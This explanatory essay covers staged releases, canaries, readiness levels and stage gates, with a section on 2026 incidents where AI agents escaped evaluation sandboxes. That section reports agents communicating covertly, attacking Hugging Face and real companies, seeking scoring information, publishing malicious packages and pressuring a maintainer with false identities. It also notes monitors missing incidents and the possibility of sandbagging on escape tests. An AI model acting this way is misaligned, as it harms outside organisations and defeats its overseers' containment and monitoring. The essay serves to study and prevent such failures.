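A very small first stage would have revealed the fault, because nearly every running machine that loaded the file was bound to crash. Rare faults take a larger sample to find. The file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. If CrowdStrike had sent it to one in a thousand of the machines that eventually crashed, and had taken just as long to react, about 8,500 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Loading the file on one test computer would probably have revealed the fault, but at the time the company did not test every new rule by running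 it in the part of Falcon that reads the rules.

A canary can detect this kind of crash only if the monitoring counts machines that stop reporting. A crashed computer may send no error report, so an average over the machines still reporting could look normal.

### Why the rollback did not restore the machines

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected every machine that connected later but did not repair those that had already crashed. Falcon loads early in Windows startup, so a machine could crash again before it could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike advised customers to restart their machines on a wired connection, which would get them online sooner than Wi-Fi.

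GeekWire reported that if restarting failed, someone had to start the machine in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the file. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, staff had to do this on each computer unless administrators could automate it. Machines with encrypted disks might also need a recovery key.

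CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. By 29 July, the number of its Windows sensors online was about 99% of the level before the update, which was within the normal weekly variation. CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file in little more than an hour, but recovery took up to ten days. A rollback limits harm only if the affected machines can still receive it. Engineers can check this in advance by installing a deliberately broken update on a few machines and trying to restore them remotely.

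After the outage, CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. It now tests every new rule, and tests each input with a specific pattern instead of a wildcard. New rules go to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, with a wait after each step, and customers can choose when and where to install them. The staged release is the most useful of these changes against other faults, because it can limit damage from a mistake that nobody thought to check for.

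Microsoft at first mainly helped with repairs, and reports that it engaged more than 5,000 support engineers and provided a recovery tool (Microsoft, 2024). It has since enabled Windows to download a repair over the network when a machine fails to start, and has worked with security companies on moving their products out of the kernel. Both changes would reduce the damage from a bad update even if every test missed the fault.

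### Google Cloud and Cloudflare in 2025

A year after the CrowdStrike outage, a similar fault disrupted Google Cloud worldwide, although Google had released the faulty code region by region. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), the faulty part could run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made such a change during the rollout. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, describes the code as dormant until such a change.

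On 12 June 2025, a policy change with blank fields entered the database that Google uses to manage customers' quotas. The database copied the change around the world within seconds, and in every region the new code crashed repeatedly when it tried to use the blank fields. The earlier rollout had not exposed this fault because the code was inactive at the time.

Google had built an emergency switch to turn the code off, but it had not put the code behind a feature flag. Google claimed that a flag would have let engineers catch the fault in staging, according to a copy of its report on the status page of Ventrata, a customer. This is plausible, but only if somebody had also tried a policy with blank fields while the flag was still off for most projects. If engineers had turned the flag on everywhere before such a policy appeared, the outcome would have been much the same.

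Flags also create a new way to fail, because changing a flag is itself a configuration change. Google Cloud (2025) reports that a configuration change on 19 May 2025 mistakenly disabled a flag and caused problems for 8 hours and 42 minutes.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had two comparable outages later that year. On 18 November, a file that helps to identify automated traffic doubled in size, spread across the network and exceeded a limit in the software. On 5 December, engineers responding to a security hole in widely used web software turned off an internal testing tool through a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds. The change triggered an old bug.

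At both companies, some configuration changes could still spread worldwide almost at once. These outages do not show how risky each change is, because the companies do not say how many similar changes went through safely. But Google reports that releases of programs or configuration trigger most of its incidents, so there is little reason to treat configuration changes as safer than program changes.

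### What canaries miss

Even a well-run canary stage finds only some faults. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that Waze, the navigation company owned by Google, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. The figure is the company's own estimate, and the article promotes a tool for canary releases.

A canary stage can end before a slow fault causes a failure. Suppose a program fails to release memory it has finished using, and loses 10 megabytes an hour on a machine with 8,000 megabytes to spare. The machine will run out of memory after about 33 days, but it will lose only 5 megabytes during a half-hour canary stage. Engineers can look for a steady rise in memory use instead of waiting for a crash, if they have thought to measure it.

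Some problems appear only when every machine has the new version. Suppose the old version makes one database query per request and the new version makes three. With 5% of traffic on the new version, the database handles only 10% more queries. With all traffic on the new version, the load triples and the database may fail. If engineers run the canary at a quiet hour, even the 10% increase may go unnoticed.

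The two groups can also affect each other because they usually share databases and networks. If the canary overloads a shared database, the control group slows down too, and comparing them may show no difference. Google therefore advises engineers to check absolute limits, such as the longest acceptable response time, as well as the difference between the groups.

Staged rollouts can also miss faults that occur only in rare settings. A fault that affects one machine in 100,000 would affect about 85 machines out of 8.5 million, and a first stage of 8,500 machines has only an 8% chance of including one of them. Those 85 machines might all belong to the same hospital network. A company has good reason to keep hospitals out of its first stage, but that stage would then miss any fault that occurs only on hospital machines.

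Finally, some effects are irreversible. A rollback restores the old program, but it does not restore customer records that the new one deleted or make leaked data secret again. Even a 1% stage may be too large for a change that can delete records. Engineers can instead shadow-run the change on a copy of the data, or keep deleted records for a few weeks before erasing them. The shadow run needs to be isolated from live systems, since a copied request to a billing system could charge a real customer twice.

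### The case for speed

Security companies have reason to send some updates quickly, because delays leave customers exposed to attacks that the updates would stop. CrowdStrike argues that its responses must keep pace with attackers. Its customers can now pause rule updates, but the non-profit Center for Internet Security warns in *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* that Falcon becomes less effective over time if they do.

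A rough calculation shows when delaying an update is worthwhile. Suppose one update in 10,000 would crash 8.5 million machines, and a one-hour canary stage would catch nearly all such faults. The stage would then prevent about 850 crashes per update on average. With these invented figures, the delay is worthwhile unless attackers would break into more than 850 machines during that hour. The threshold should be lower if a break-in does more damage than a crash, as it often does.

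The July 2024 update does not seem to have been urgent. CrowdStrike sent the new rules to gather information about possible new methods of attack, and it had last released rules for this feature in April. Waiting an hour would have done very little harm. When an attack is already spreading, a company can still release an update to some machines a few minutes before the rest, which is long enough to reveal an immediate crash but too short to reveal most slower faults.

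There is evidence that canaries can do more harm than they prevent when mistakes are minor. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) studied machine-learning models that engineers retrain as the data changes. Their system put each retrained model through a two-stage canary before fully deploying it. They ran it on 13 data streams and scored it by the number of correct predictions, minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the penalty for retraining was no larger than that for one wrong prediction, removing the canary and its rollbacks improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams.

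Policies that simply retrained scored higher than the canary even on a stream designed to show the value of rollbacks, in which the input data became corrupted. The canary system did roll back bad models on that stream. These results apply to small, repeated errors of equal weight. They are weak evidence about updates that could stop a hospital's computers, where one failure may outweigh years of small gains.

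Companies can also reduce the damage from a fast update without delaying it, by having the program reject any file it cannot read safely and keep using the last good one. Falcon and Google's quota code both lacked the checks needed to handle bad data. Such checks limit crashes, but they do not help if the program can read a file and follows a harmful instruction in it.

### AI-written code and agents that change themselves

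Canary releases are attractive for AI-written code because engineers can run them without understanding the code. Dauginis and Chen make this case in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, drawing on their work at CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for delivery restaurants. They have not yet seen code quality fall, which they credit to careful human inspection, but they expect companies to want lighter safeguards as AI writes more of the code. More than 80% of the company's service releases already go through a canary.

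More code may also mean less time to test each change. If AI tools raise the number of releases from 20 a day to 100, a company that runs one canary at a time has about 14 minutes for each instead of 72. It could run several canaries at once or combine many changes in one release, but engineers may then struggle to tell which change caused a fault. Canary releases are therefore a weak substitute for reading the code, particularly when a fault may stay dormant, as it did at Google.

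The problem is harder with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using software tools) that can rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a sequence of checks that such changes must pass. The agent may suggest an update but does not control the test. Testers freeze the proposed version, try it on fresh tasks and check that it obeys fixed rules, such as limits on which tools it may use. They then run it as a canary with restricted traffic and permissions.

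The agent must not change itself during the canary stage. If it did, the version that finished the trial would differ from the one that passed the earlier tests. Any further change creates a new candidate, which normally starts again from the first gate. Engineers must start a new safety record after each repair for the same reason, but the rule matters more here because an agent could make many changes in a day.

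Lonkar also addresses gradual decline. Suppose each new version may score one point lower than the previous version on a safety test. After 30 updates, the agent could be 30 points worse without ever failing a comparison. Lonkar would therefore compare each candidate with a fixed reference version. If testers later replace the reference, they must test the new one against the old one and keep a running total of the permitted losses. After *K* replacements, the agent can be worse than the original by at most

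*ε* + *ρ*₁ + *ρ*₂ + … + *ρ*ₖ,

where *ε* is the loss allowed against the current reference, and each *ρ* is the loss allowed at one replacement. This limit holds only if the measurements are sound and the testers use the same test throughout.

Rolling back an agent also undoes less than rolling back an ordinary program. Restoring the agent's old instructions does not unsend an email or reverse a payment, and restoring its memory requires a saved copy. Lonkar suggests shadow running or human approval for agents that can alter records or start outside processes.

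The scoring system can also fail by scoring the agent's changes too high. Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten updates in which harmful updates lowered the true score by 0.10, but the scoring system overrated every update by 0.25. The harmful updates so appeared to be gains of 0.15, well above the required 0.05. Without correcting for the scoring error, testers accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the series. When they also measured that error against a trusted procedure, they accepted no harmful updates.

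The correction needs a lot of data. The testers accepted only about 66% of the beneficial updates with 5,000 trials in each of two sets for every measure, and essentially all of them with 20,000 trials in each set. Lonkar has not tried the method on a real agent, where each trial might be a long task. If each task took an hour, 100 copies of the agent would need more than eight days to complete one set of 20,000, and the candidate would have to stay unchanged throughout.

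## Test environments for AI systems, and the breaches of 2026

Before engineers send a program to even 1% of machines, they can run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where a failure should harm nothing outside it. For example, if an oracle writes software to control a reactor, engineers can run the software for weeks against a simulated reactor, on a virtual computer with no connection to real valves. They then delete the virtual computer, along with anything the program did to it.

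AI developers test agents in much the same way, using a sandbox that carries out each agent's actions, such as running a command or editing a file. A sealed sandbox should keep the agent off the internet and away from the developer's internal systems. It should also keep agents in separate test runs from contacting one another, since contact between them can turn many small tests into one large test.

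Isolation matters most in cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computers. In a typical exercise, testers hide a piece of information on a simulated network and tell the agent to retrieve it. They often switch off the model's safeguards first to see what it can do without them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on one such evaluation, the company's ordinary product setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. If that figure is right, a sandboxed test without this setup is safer for outsiders than an unsandboxed test with it only if the sandbox fails less than once in 100 runs.

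In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that models had acted against real targets during cyber evaluations.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

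From 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though the company reports no effect on its customers' data.

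The agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score their tasks. Many had tasks they could not solve. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Removing those 198 tasks beforehand would probably have given the agents much less reason to look outside the sandbox, though it would not have strengthened the sandbox itself.

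OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, so the security team rebuilt the affected service and the evaluations resumed. Like the staff in Rennes, OpenAI carried on after an early warning, in its case because the people responsible for responding to the outage did not know that the agents had been communicating.

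### The open connection at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 runs led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The runs took place in environments built by Irregular, a security-testing company. Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access, but the environments were connected, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

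In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a fifth, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth, a research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) reports that the first search missed a fourth incident, which occurred in January and was discovered only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

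Irregular also tested models for OpenAI and Meta. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website after mistaking it for part of an exercise. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model also compromised an outside organisation during testing at Irregular. According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026), Irregular attributed the Meta case to the problem Anthropic had already disclosed.

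The accounts differ on how widespread the fault was. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. Either way, three competing developers relied on the same contractor to limit the harm their tests could do, so its mistakes affected all of them.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September, it had concluded instead that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and behaved recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on unless the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection that let the models reach outsiders therefore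 doesn't fully explain the attacks.

### Internet access switched on deliberately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

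Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

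AISI's sandbox also separated the agents from the institute's internal systems, and that barrier held. But none of the agents tried to break through it, so this is weak evidence of its strength.

### How well the harm caps worked

| Case | Internet access | Known scale | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Blocked, but agents got through | About 700 agents in the attack | Warning signs in late May; attack traced on 20 July, nine days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face |
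| Anthropic at Irregular | Left open by mistake | Seven runs, four incidents | Up to about seven months |
| UK AISI | On by choice | 10 of 122 runs | About three days |

At Irregular, everyone assumed that the environment was sealed, and nobody adequately checked. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on "a single layer of defense". OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but agents exploited flaws that were unknown at the time. AISI had not sealed its environment, because it had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

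These failures need different remedies. A short check before each run should find a connection that someone left open. It won't find an unknown flaw in the software, so testers also need a second barrier that doesn't depend on the first. If the test needs the internet, testers can restrict which outside systems the agent can reach, as AISI now plans to do.

*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments. That seems fair for OpenAI's case. But the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which fits the cases at Irregular better.

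Slow discovery made the failures worse. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of the first alert, but that alert came on 28 July, and the agents had been active since 25 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed nothing.

Monitoring a cyber evaluation is unusually hard because the agent is supposed to behave like an attacker. Irregular notes that ordinary monitoring tools also flag most legitimate actions, and that the incidents usually began hundreds of steps into a run. With hindsight, OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But Anthropic found that one set of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they classified the environment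 as simulated based on the model's written reasoning.

### What the organisations paused and changed

OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training runs stayed on hold after that, while smaller ones continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models.

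Some of the changes amount to better gates. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes stopping the default, whereas in July the evaluations continued until somebody understood what was wrong.

Anthropic has asked outside testers to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to confirm that each task can be solved. Testers should also let the model try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. This tests the sandbox on a small scale before anyone relies on it for thousands of runs. However, a model may fail to escape because it didn't try hard enough, and it could hold back if it recognises the test.

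Stricter isolation also makes the evaluations less informative. Real attackers use the internet, and Irregular argues that some threats can't be simulated properly without it. Bravo's planners faced the same conflict between safety and measurement. A copy of selected websites inside the sandbox might preserve some realism, but testers would have to guess which sites an attacker would use.

### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

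Anthropic's first search found unauthorised access in about one run in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12. Irregular reports incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 "advanced simulations" but does not say how many it ran.

The first two figures differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, largely because they measure different things. Every agent in AISI's evaluation had internet access, whereas Anthropic counted runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained access and did not report how many had a working connection. Anthropic's first search also missed the transcripts that contained the January incident. Outsiders would need the number of runs with an open connection to calculate how often a model misuses one, and the total number of runs meant to be sealed to calculate how often isolation fails. No developer has published either number.

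The runs were not independent trials. Four of Anthropic's first six runs hit the same company because of one coincidence of names, and some of AISI's agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Clean runs are also weak evidence in such small samples. The other five models in AISI's evaluation took no unsanctioned action in a combined 44 runs, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 7% of runs.

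Better figures would require giving outsiders more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar incidents. Wijk and his colleagues had over a thousand transcripts, but OpenAI's earlier training incidents were outside their scope, and the company could remove non-public information from their report.

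### Releasing a model in stages

Once a model has passed internal tests, the developer can give it to a few users first, as in a canary release. This can also limit misuse if the developer chooses those users carefully.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. It considered the model capable enough at hacking to need its strictest precautions. Before the release, it had kept many internal Astra projects paused until it could move them to more secure systems. According to the company's announcement, the release began on 3 September 2026 with a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow within days. The general version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full capability for a small group of testers.

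The limit on capability probably matters more than the limit on numbers, which was to last only a few days.

Staged release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The model that drove it was for internal use only, yet hundreds of copies took part. Before release, the number of running copies and what they can reach are better measures of exposure than the number of users.

Restricting one model also helps only for a limited time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have already downloaded, so the last useful check on a downloadable model comes before publication.

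### Trials under a regulator's supervision

Governments have also created supervised trials. The European Union's AI Act provides for "regulatory sandboxes", in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a public authority. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement and need not involve an isolated computer. The authority can suspend the testing if there is no way to reduce a serious risk. The company remains liable for harm to others, but it faces no administrative fines under the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

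Britain's medicines regulator runs a comparable scheme, the AI Airlock, for medical devices that use AI. It began in 2024 with a few products, and works with their makers to find out what evidence would show that such a device is safe.

Both schemes are attractive mainly because someone other than the designer examines the test plan. A common objection is that protection from fines favours companies whose products are least understood. Regulators who spend months helping a company may also find it harder to reject its product later. Regulators can learn which questions to ask from a handful of products, but that sample is far too small to show how often such products fail.

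Neither scheme would have automatically covered the breaches of 2026. Companies choose whether to apply to a regulatory sandbox, and the AI Act largely exempts pre-market testing unless it takes place in real-world conditions. The evaluations at OpenAI and Irregular were supposed to be isolated from the real world, so nobody would have had an obvious reason to ask a regulator to supervise them.

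## Readiness levels and stage gates in large programmes

A satellite or a fighter aircraft combines many new technologies, and engineers test most of them separately before testing the whole. The people paying for the work need a common way to describe how mature each technology is. Many use technology readiness levels (TRLs), a scale that NASA introduced in the 1980s. It had seven levels at first and later nine, according to *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels* by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The table paraphrases the definitions in *Defense Acquisitions* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

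| Level | What people have shown | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principle holds | On paper |
| 2 | The principle might have a particular use | On paper |
| 3 | Separate parts behave as the idea requires | Laboratory |
| 4 | Rough versions of the parts work together | Laboratory |
| 5 | Realistic versions of the parts work together | Simulated conditions of use |
| 6 | A prototype close to the final product works | Realistic laboratory or restricted trial |
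| 7 | A prototype at or near the final product works | Real conditions of use |
| 8 | The finished product passes its qualification tests | Real conditions of use |
| 9 | The finished product does its job | Ordinary service |

A level 4 test can leave out most of the final product. In a 1995 white paper that the National Academies later reprinted, John Mankins of NASA gave the example of a new control method for a vehicle's electronics. Testers might run it on a laboratory bench with a few real components, such as gyroscopes, and simulated signals from the vehicle. Level 6 requires testing a nearly final prototype in a "relevant environment", which reproduces the conditions that matter most, such as vibration or vacuum, and level 7 requires flying the prototype.

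NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* also sets out the evidence a technology needs to leave each level. For level 1, the evidence is a peer-reviewed publication of the research behind the idea. For level 9, it is documented results from a mission, according to the National Academies' *A Constrained Space Exploration Technology Program* (2008).

### The Airborne Laser

The Airborne Laser was a chemical laser in a Boeing 747 that the US Department of Defense hoped would destroy missiles soon after launch. At readiness levels 1 to 3, researchers would have to show that a chemical reaction can power a strong beam, propose using it against missiles, and test the reaction and the optics separately. At levels 4 and 5, they would join a small laser to its mirrors and then add simulated vibration and turbulent air.

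GAO reported that by early 2006 the programme office rated the laser at about level 6. All six of its modules had fired together in November 2004, but too briefly to predict their power. In December 2005 the beam lasted more than ten seconds, at about 83% of the intended power. For level 7, the aircraft had to shoot down a missile in flight, which required the laser, the aiming system and the aircraft to work together.

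It did this in February 2010. The department ended the programme soon afterwards, largely because officials doubted that the laser had enough range for a real war. The readiness scale had measured progress towards a working laser, but officials had to judge separately whether it was worth having.

### Cooper's stage gates

Robert Cooper, a Canadian business professor who studied why new products fail, described a procedure for such decisions in a 1990 article and called it a stage-gate system. In his typical version, a company quickly assesses an idea, investigates it in detail, develops the product, tests it, and then starts full production. Each stage usually costs more than the one before, so the company tries to find the most serious problems early, before it has spent much money.

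Before each stage, the project team must bring specified evidence to a gate, where senior managers who control the budget judge it against preset criteria. Some criteria are compulsory, and a project that fails any of them stops. Managers score the project on the remaining criteria and compare it with other possible uses of the budget. They can then approve the next stage, end the project, put it on hold or send it back for more work. The phases of a drug trial follow much the same pattern.

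GAO judges weapons programmes by three similar gates, which it calls knowledge points. By the start of development, every critical technology should have reached level 7. By the main design review, engineers should have released at least 90% of the drawings. By the start of production, the factory should be making parts consistently within tolerance.

### Weapons programmes that started too early

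In 2006, GAO assessed 52 weapons programmes worth about $850 billion. Programmes that started development with mature technologies had exceeded their first full estimate of research and development costs by 4.8% on average, compared with 34.9% for those that started with immature ones. GAO found a similar gap in 2007, with cost growth of 2.6% and 32.3% respectively.

The Department of Defense objected that its own policy required only level 6. GAO found that costs grew by an average of 18.8% in programmes that met this lower standard, about four times as much as in those that met the stricter one.

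These averages are probably based on very few programmes. GAO's figures on maturity at the start of development cover 30 programmes, and only 10%, or three, had all their critical technologies at level 7. About seven had them all at level 6 or higher. If the cost averages cover the same programmes and count each one equally, the four that had reached only level 6 overran by roughly 30%, almost as much as the immature ones. Most of the benefit would then come from testing in real conditions, but four programmes are far too few to establish this.

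Later analyses give mixed evidence on the benefits of mature technology. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) describes an exploratory study of eight recommended practices in 17 programmes in production. Three practices were associated with significantly lower cost and schedule growth, including having every critical technology at about readiness level 6 before development. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) again lists three significant practices, but technology maturity is no longer one of them.

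| Practice in the 2020 analysis | Growth in cost per unit, with and without the practice | Growth in schedule, with and without the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design review before development | −13.1% and 33.6% | 11.6% and 46.3% |
| 90% of drawings released by the critical design review | 5.5% and 45.1% | 10.3% and 50.3% |
| Integrated prototype tested by the critical design review | Not listed | 13.3% and 43.2% |

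The gaps are large, but the list changes from one year to the next, as tends to happen with small samples. Comparing eight practices on both cost and schedule takes 16 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one of them would look significant by chance alone.

The latest assessment, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), covers 104 programmes. It pays particular attention to a fast route the department created for prototypes and equipment it hopes to complete within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered this route with technologies at level 6 or below, and some were at level 3 or 4. Of the eight such programmes still on the route, seven still have immature technologies. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter entered with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. The department has agreed to GAO's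 recommendation that programmes on this route either start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately.

### What the comparisons leave open

The F-15EX, a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, would probably have been developed faster than a hypersonic missile under any rules, and the same may be true of many programmes that start with mature technology. Nobody assigned programmes to start early or late at random, so GAO's figures can't separate the effect of waiting from the effect of attempting something easier. Competent managers may also both wait for mature technology and control costs well. GAO reported in 2020 that it found no clear relationship between contract type and outcomes in 21 programmes, which makes contract type a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out easier projects or better managers.

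Part of the difference may also arise because GAO measures growth from a programme's first full estimate. If a government laboratory spends five years and a billion dollars maturing a technology before the programme begins, none of that counts as an overrun or a delay. A programme that waits for the technology to mature will look better even if the country pays the same amount and gets the weapon on the same day.

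Surveys of companies have similar problems. Abbie Griffin surveyed 383 firms for the Product Development & Management Association in the mid-1990s and found that nearly 60% used some form of stage-gate process, and that the more successful firms were more likely to use one. But successful firms can more easily afford formal procedures, and in such surveys the same managers usually report both whether their firm uses the procedure and how successful it is.

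These studies give moderate support to the claim that testing technologies early prevents expensive surprises. None of them measured harm to people, so they can support a safety case only by analogy.

### Who awards the level

Developers often rate the readiness of their own technology. In 2006, GAO took its readiness ratings from the programme offices and did not validate most of them. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (2000) describes built-in incentives to start programmes too soon, exaggerate performance and understate risks, which give those offices reason to rate generously.

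Generous ratings could distort GAO's comparisons in either direction. If offices rated immature technologies as mature, some troubled programmes ended up in the mature group, and the true gap is wider than the reported 4.8% against 34.9%. But GAO also says it could not always reconstruct how mature a technology had been years earlier. An office whose programme went well may remember its technology as more mature than it was, which would exaggerate the gap.

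Defenders of the scale reply that its levels refer to tests that outsiders can check. Outsiders can do so only if someone has named the technologies to be rated. GAO found in its latest assessment that 11 programmes have entered the fast route since 2018 without identifying any critical technologies. The Army identified those for its XM30 infantry vehicle only seven years after the programme joined, and several turned out to be immature.

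### Mature parts in an immature whole

The Airborne Laser had seven critical technologies, which could affect one another in 21 different pairs. Engineers might bring all seven to level 6 separately without learning whether the aircraft's vibration spoils the aim or the laser's heat warps the optics. The Army's Aerial Common Sensor, a spy plane, got into trouble of this kind. The Army cancelled the development contract after the weight of fitting the equipment to the aircraft had risen too far, according to GAO. Weight belongs to the whole aircraft, so no rating of a single sensor would have revealed it. (Only one of the plane's six critical technologies was mature at the start, so this wasn't a pure failure of integration.)

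The scale partly answers this objection, because level 7 requires a prototype that works together with its supporting systems. Engineers have also proposed separate levels for how well parts fit together. A simpler precaution is to test the whole product early, which the 2020 figures for integrated prototypes give some reason to do. Managers should also avoid averaging the levels of different parts, because a reactor with nine proven parts and an untested relief valve is no readier than the valve.

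### Gates that rarely close

A gate limits harm only if managers sometimes stop programmes there. In another 2006 report, GAO found that nearly 80% of the programmes it reviewed had not fully followed the required process before committing to development. In its main assessment that year, GAO found that a third of the programmes that had reached the decision to start production still had immature technologies, which should have been mature two gates earlier.

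Some programmes do stop, but only after many years. GAO reports that the Army ended its M-10 Booker combat vehicle after more than seven years of development. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling OCX, the control system for GPS satellites, after more than 13 years and $7 billion, but the department had not decided as of March 2026.

Continuing a project that has gone over budget is sometimes the right decision. Suppose managers expect to spend 100 on a product that will be worth 120. After spending 80, they learn that finishing it will take another 60 instead of 20. The total is now 140, so they would not have started the project had they known. But they should still finish it, because stopping would save 60 and give up a product worth 120. Managers will therefore stop few projects at late gates on financial grounds, even when everyone behaves sensibly, so most useful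 cancellations have to happen early.

This logic doesn't apply to danger, because money already spent does nothing to reduce the harm from an explosion. Safety should therefore be one of Cooper's compulsory criteria, which managers can't trade against expected profit. It also helps if the person applying the criterion is not responsible for the budget.

### Readiness and hazard

Readiness levels measure how far people have shown that something works, not how much damage it could do. T2's reactor, on its 175th batch, and Reactor 4 at Chernobyl were both finished products in ordinary service, which is level 9, when they exploded. A manager who reads a high level as a safety rating will relax when the equipment is largest and the most people are near it.

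The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) shows how far readiness and hazard can diverge. It examines eight real or imagined cases of synthetic cells, which are cell-like structures that scientists build or heavily redesign, and places several of them on the readiness scale. A fatty bubble that contains an enzyme and moves towards glucose or urea is at level 1 or 2 and poses negligible direct risk. An imagined household spray that changes colour when it detects mould is at about levels 4 to 7, and its risks also appear low.

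The most serious concerns are about the case furthest from use, a mirror-image microbe meant to absorb carbon dioxide. Nobody can build one yet. Some scientists fear that such organisms could evade immune systems and resist natural enemies, while others consider this speculative and want more evidence. A first laboratory demonstration is an early and modest step on the readiness scale, but for a mirror microbe it is the step that the concerned scientists most want to prevent.

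The readiness scale was never meant to measure danger, so every gate needs a separate estimate of the worst harm the next stage could do. For most machines that estimate grows with size and use, but for some organisms it may be close to its maximum the first time one is successfully made.

### Rating an oracle's design

The oracle's catalyst could appear to reach level 4 before it met the requirements for level 1, because chemists could make a sample and run it in a flask within weeks. NASA's level 1 calls for published, peer-reviewed research behind the concept, and there may be none for this catalyst. A strict assessor would therefore have to keep a working catalyst at the bottom of the scale, while a lenient one would rate it 4, then 6 after a successful pilot plant, although nobody would understand it any better than when the recipe arrived.

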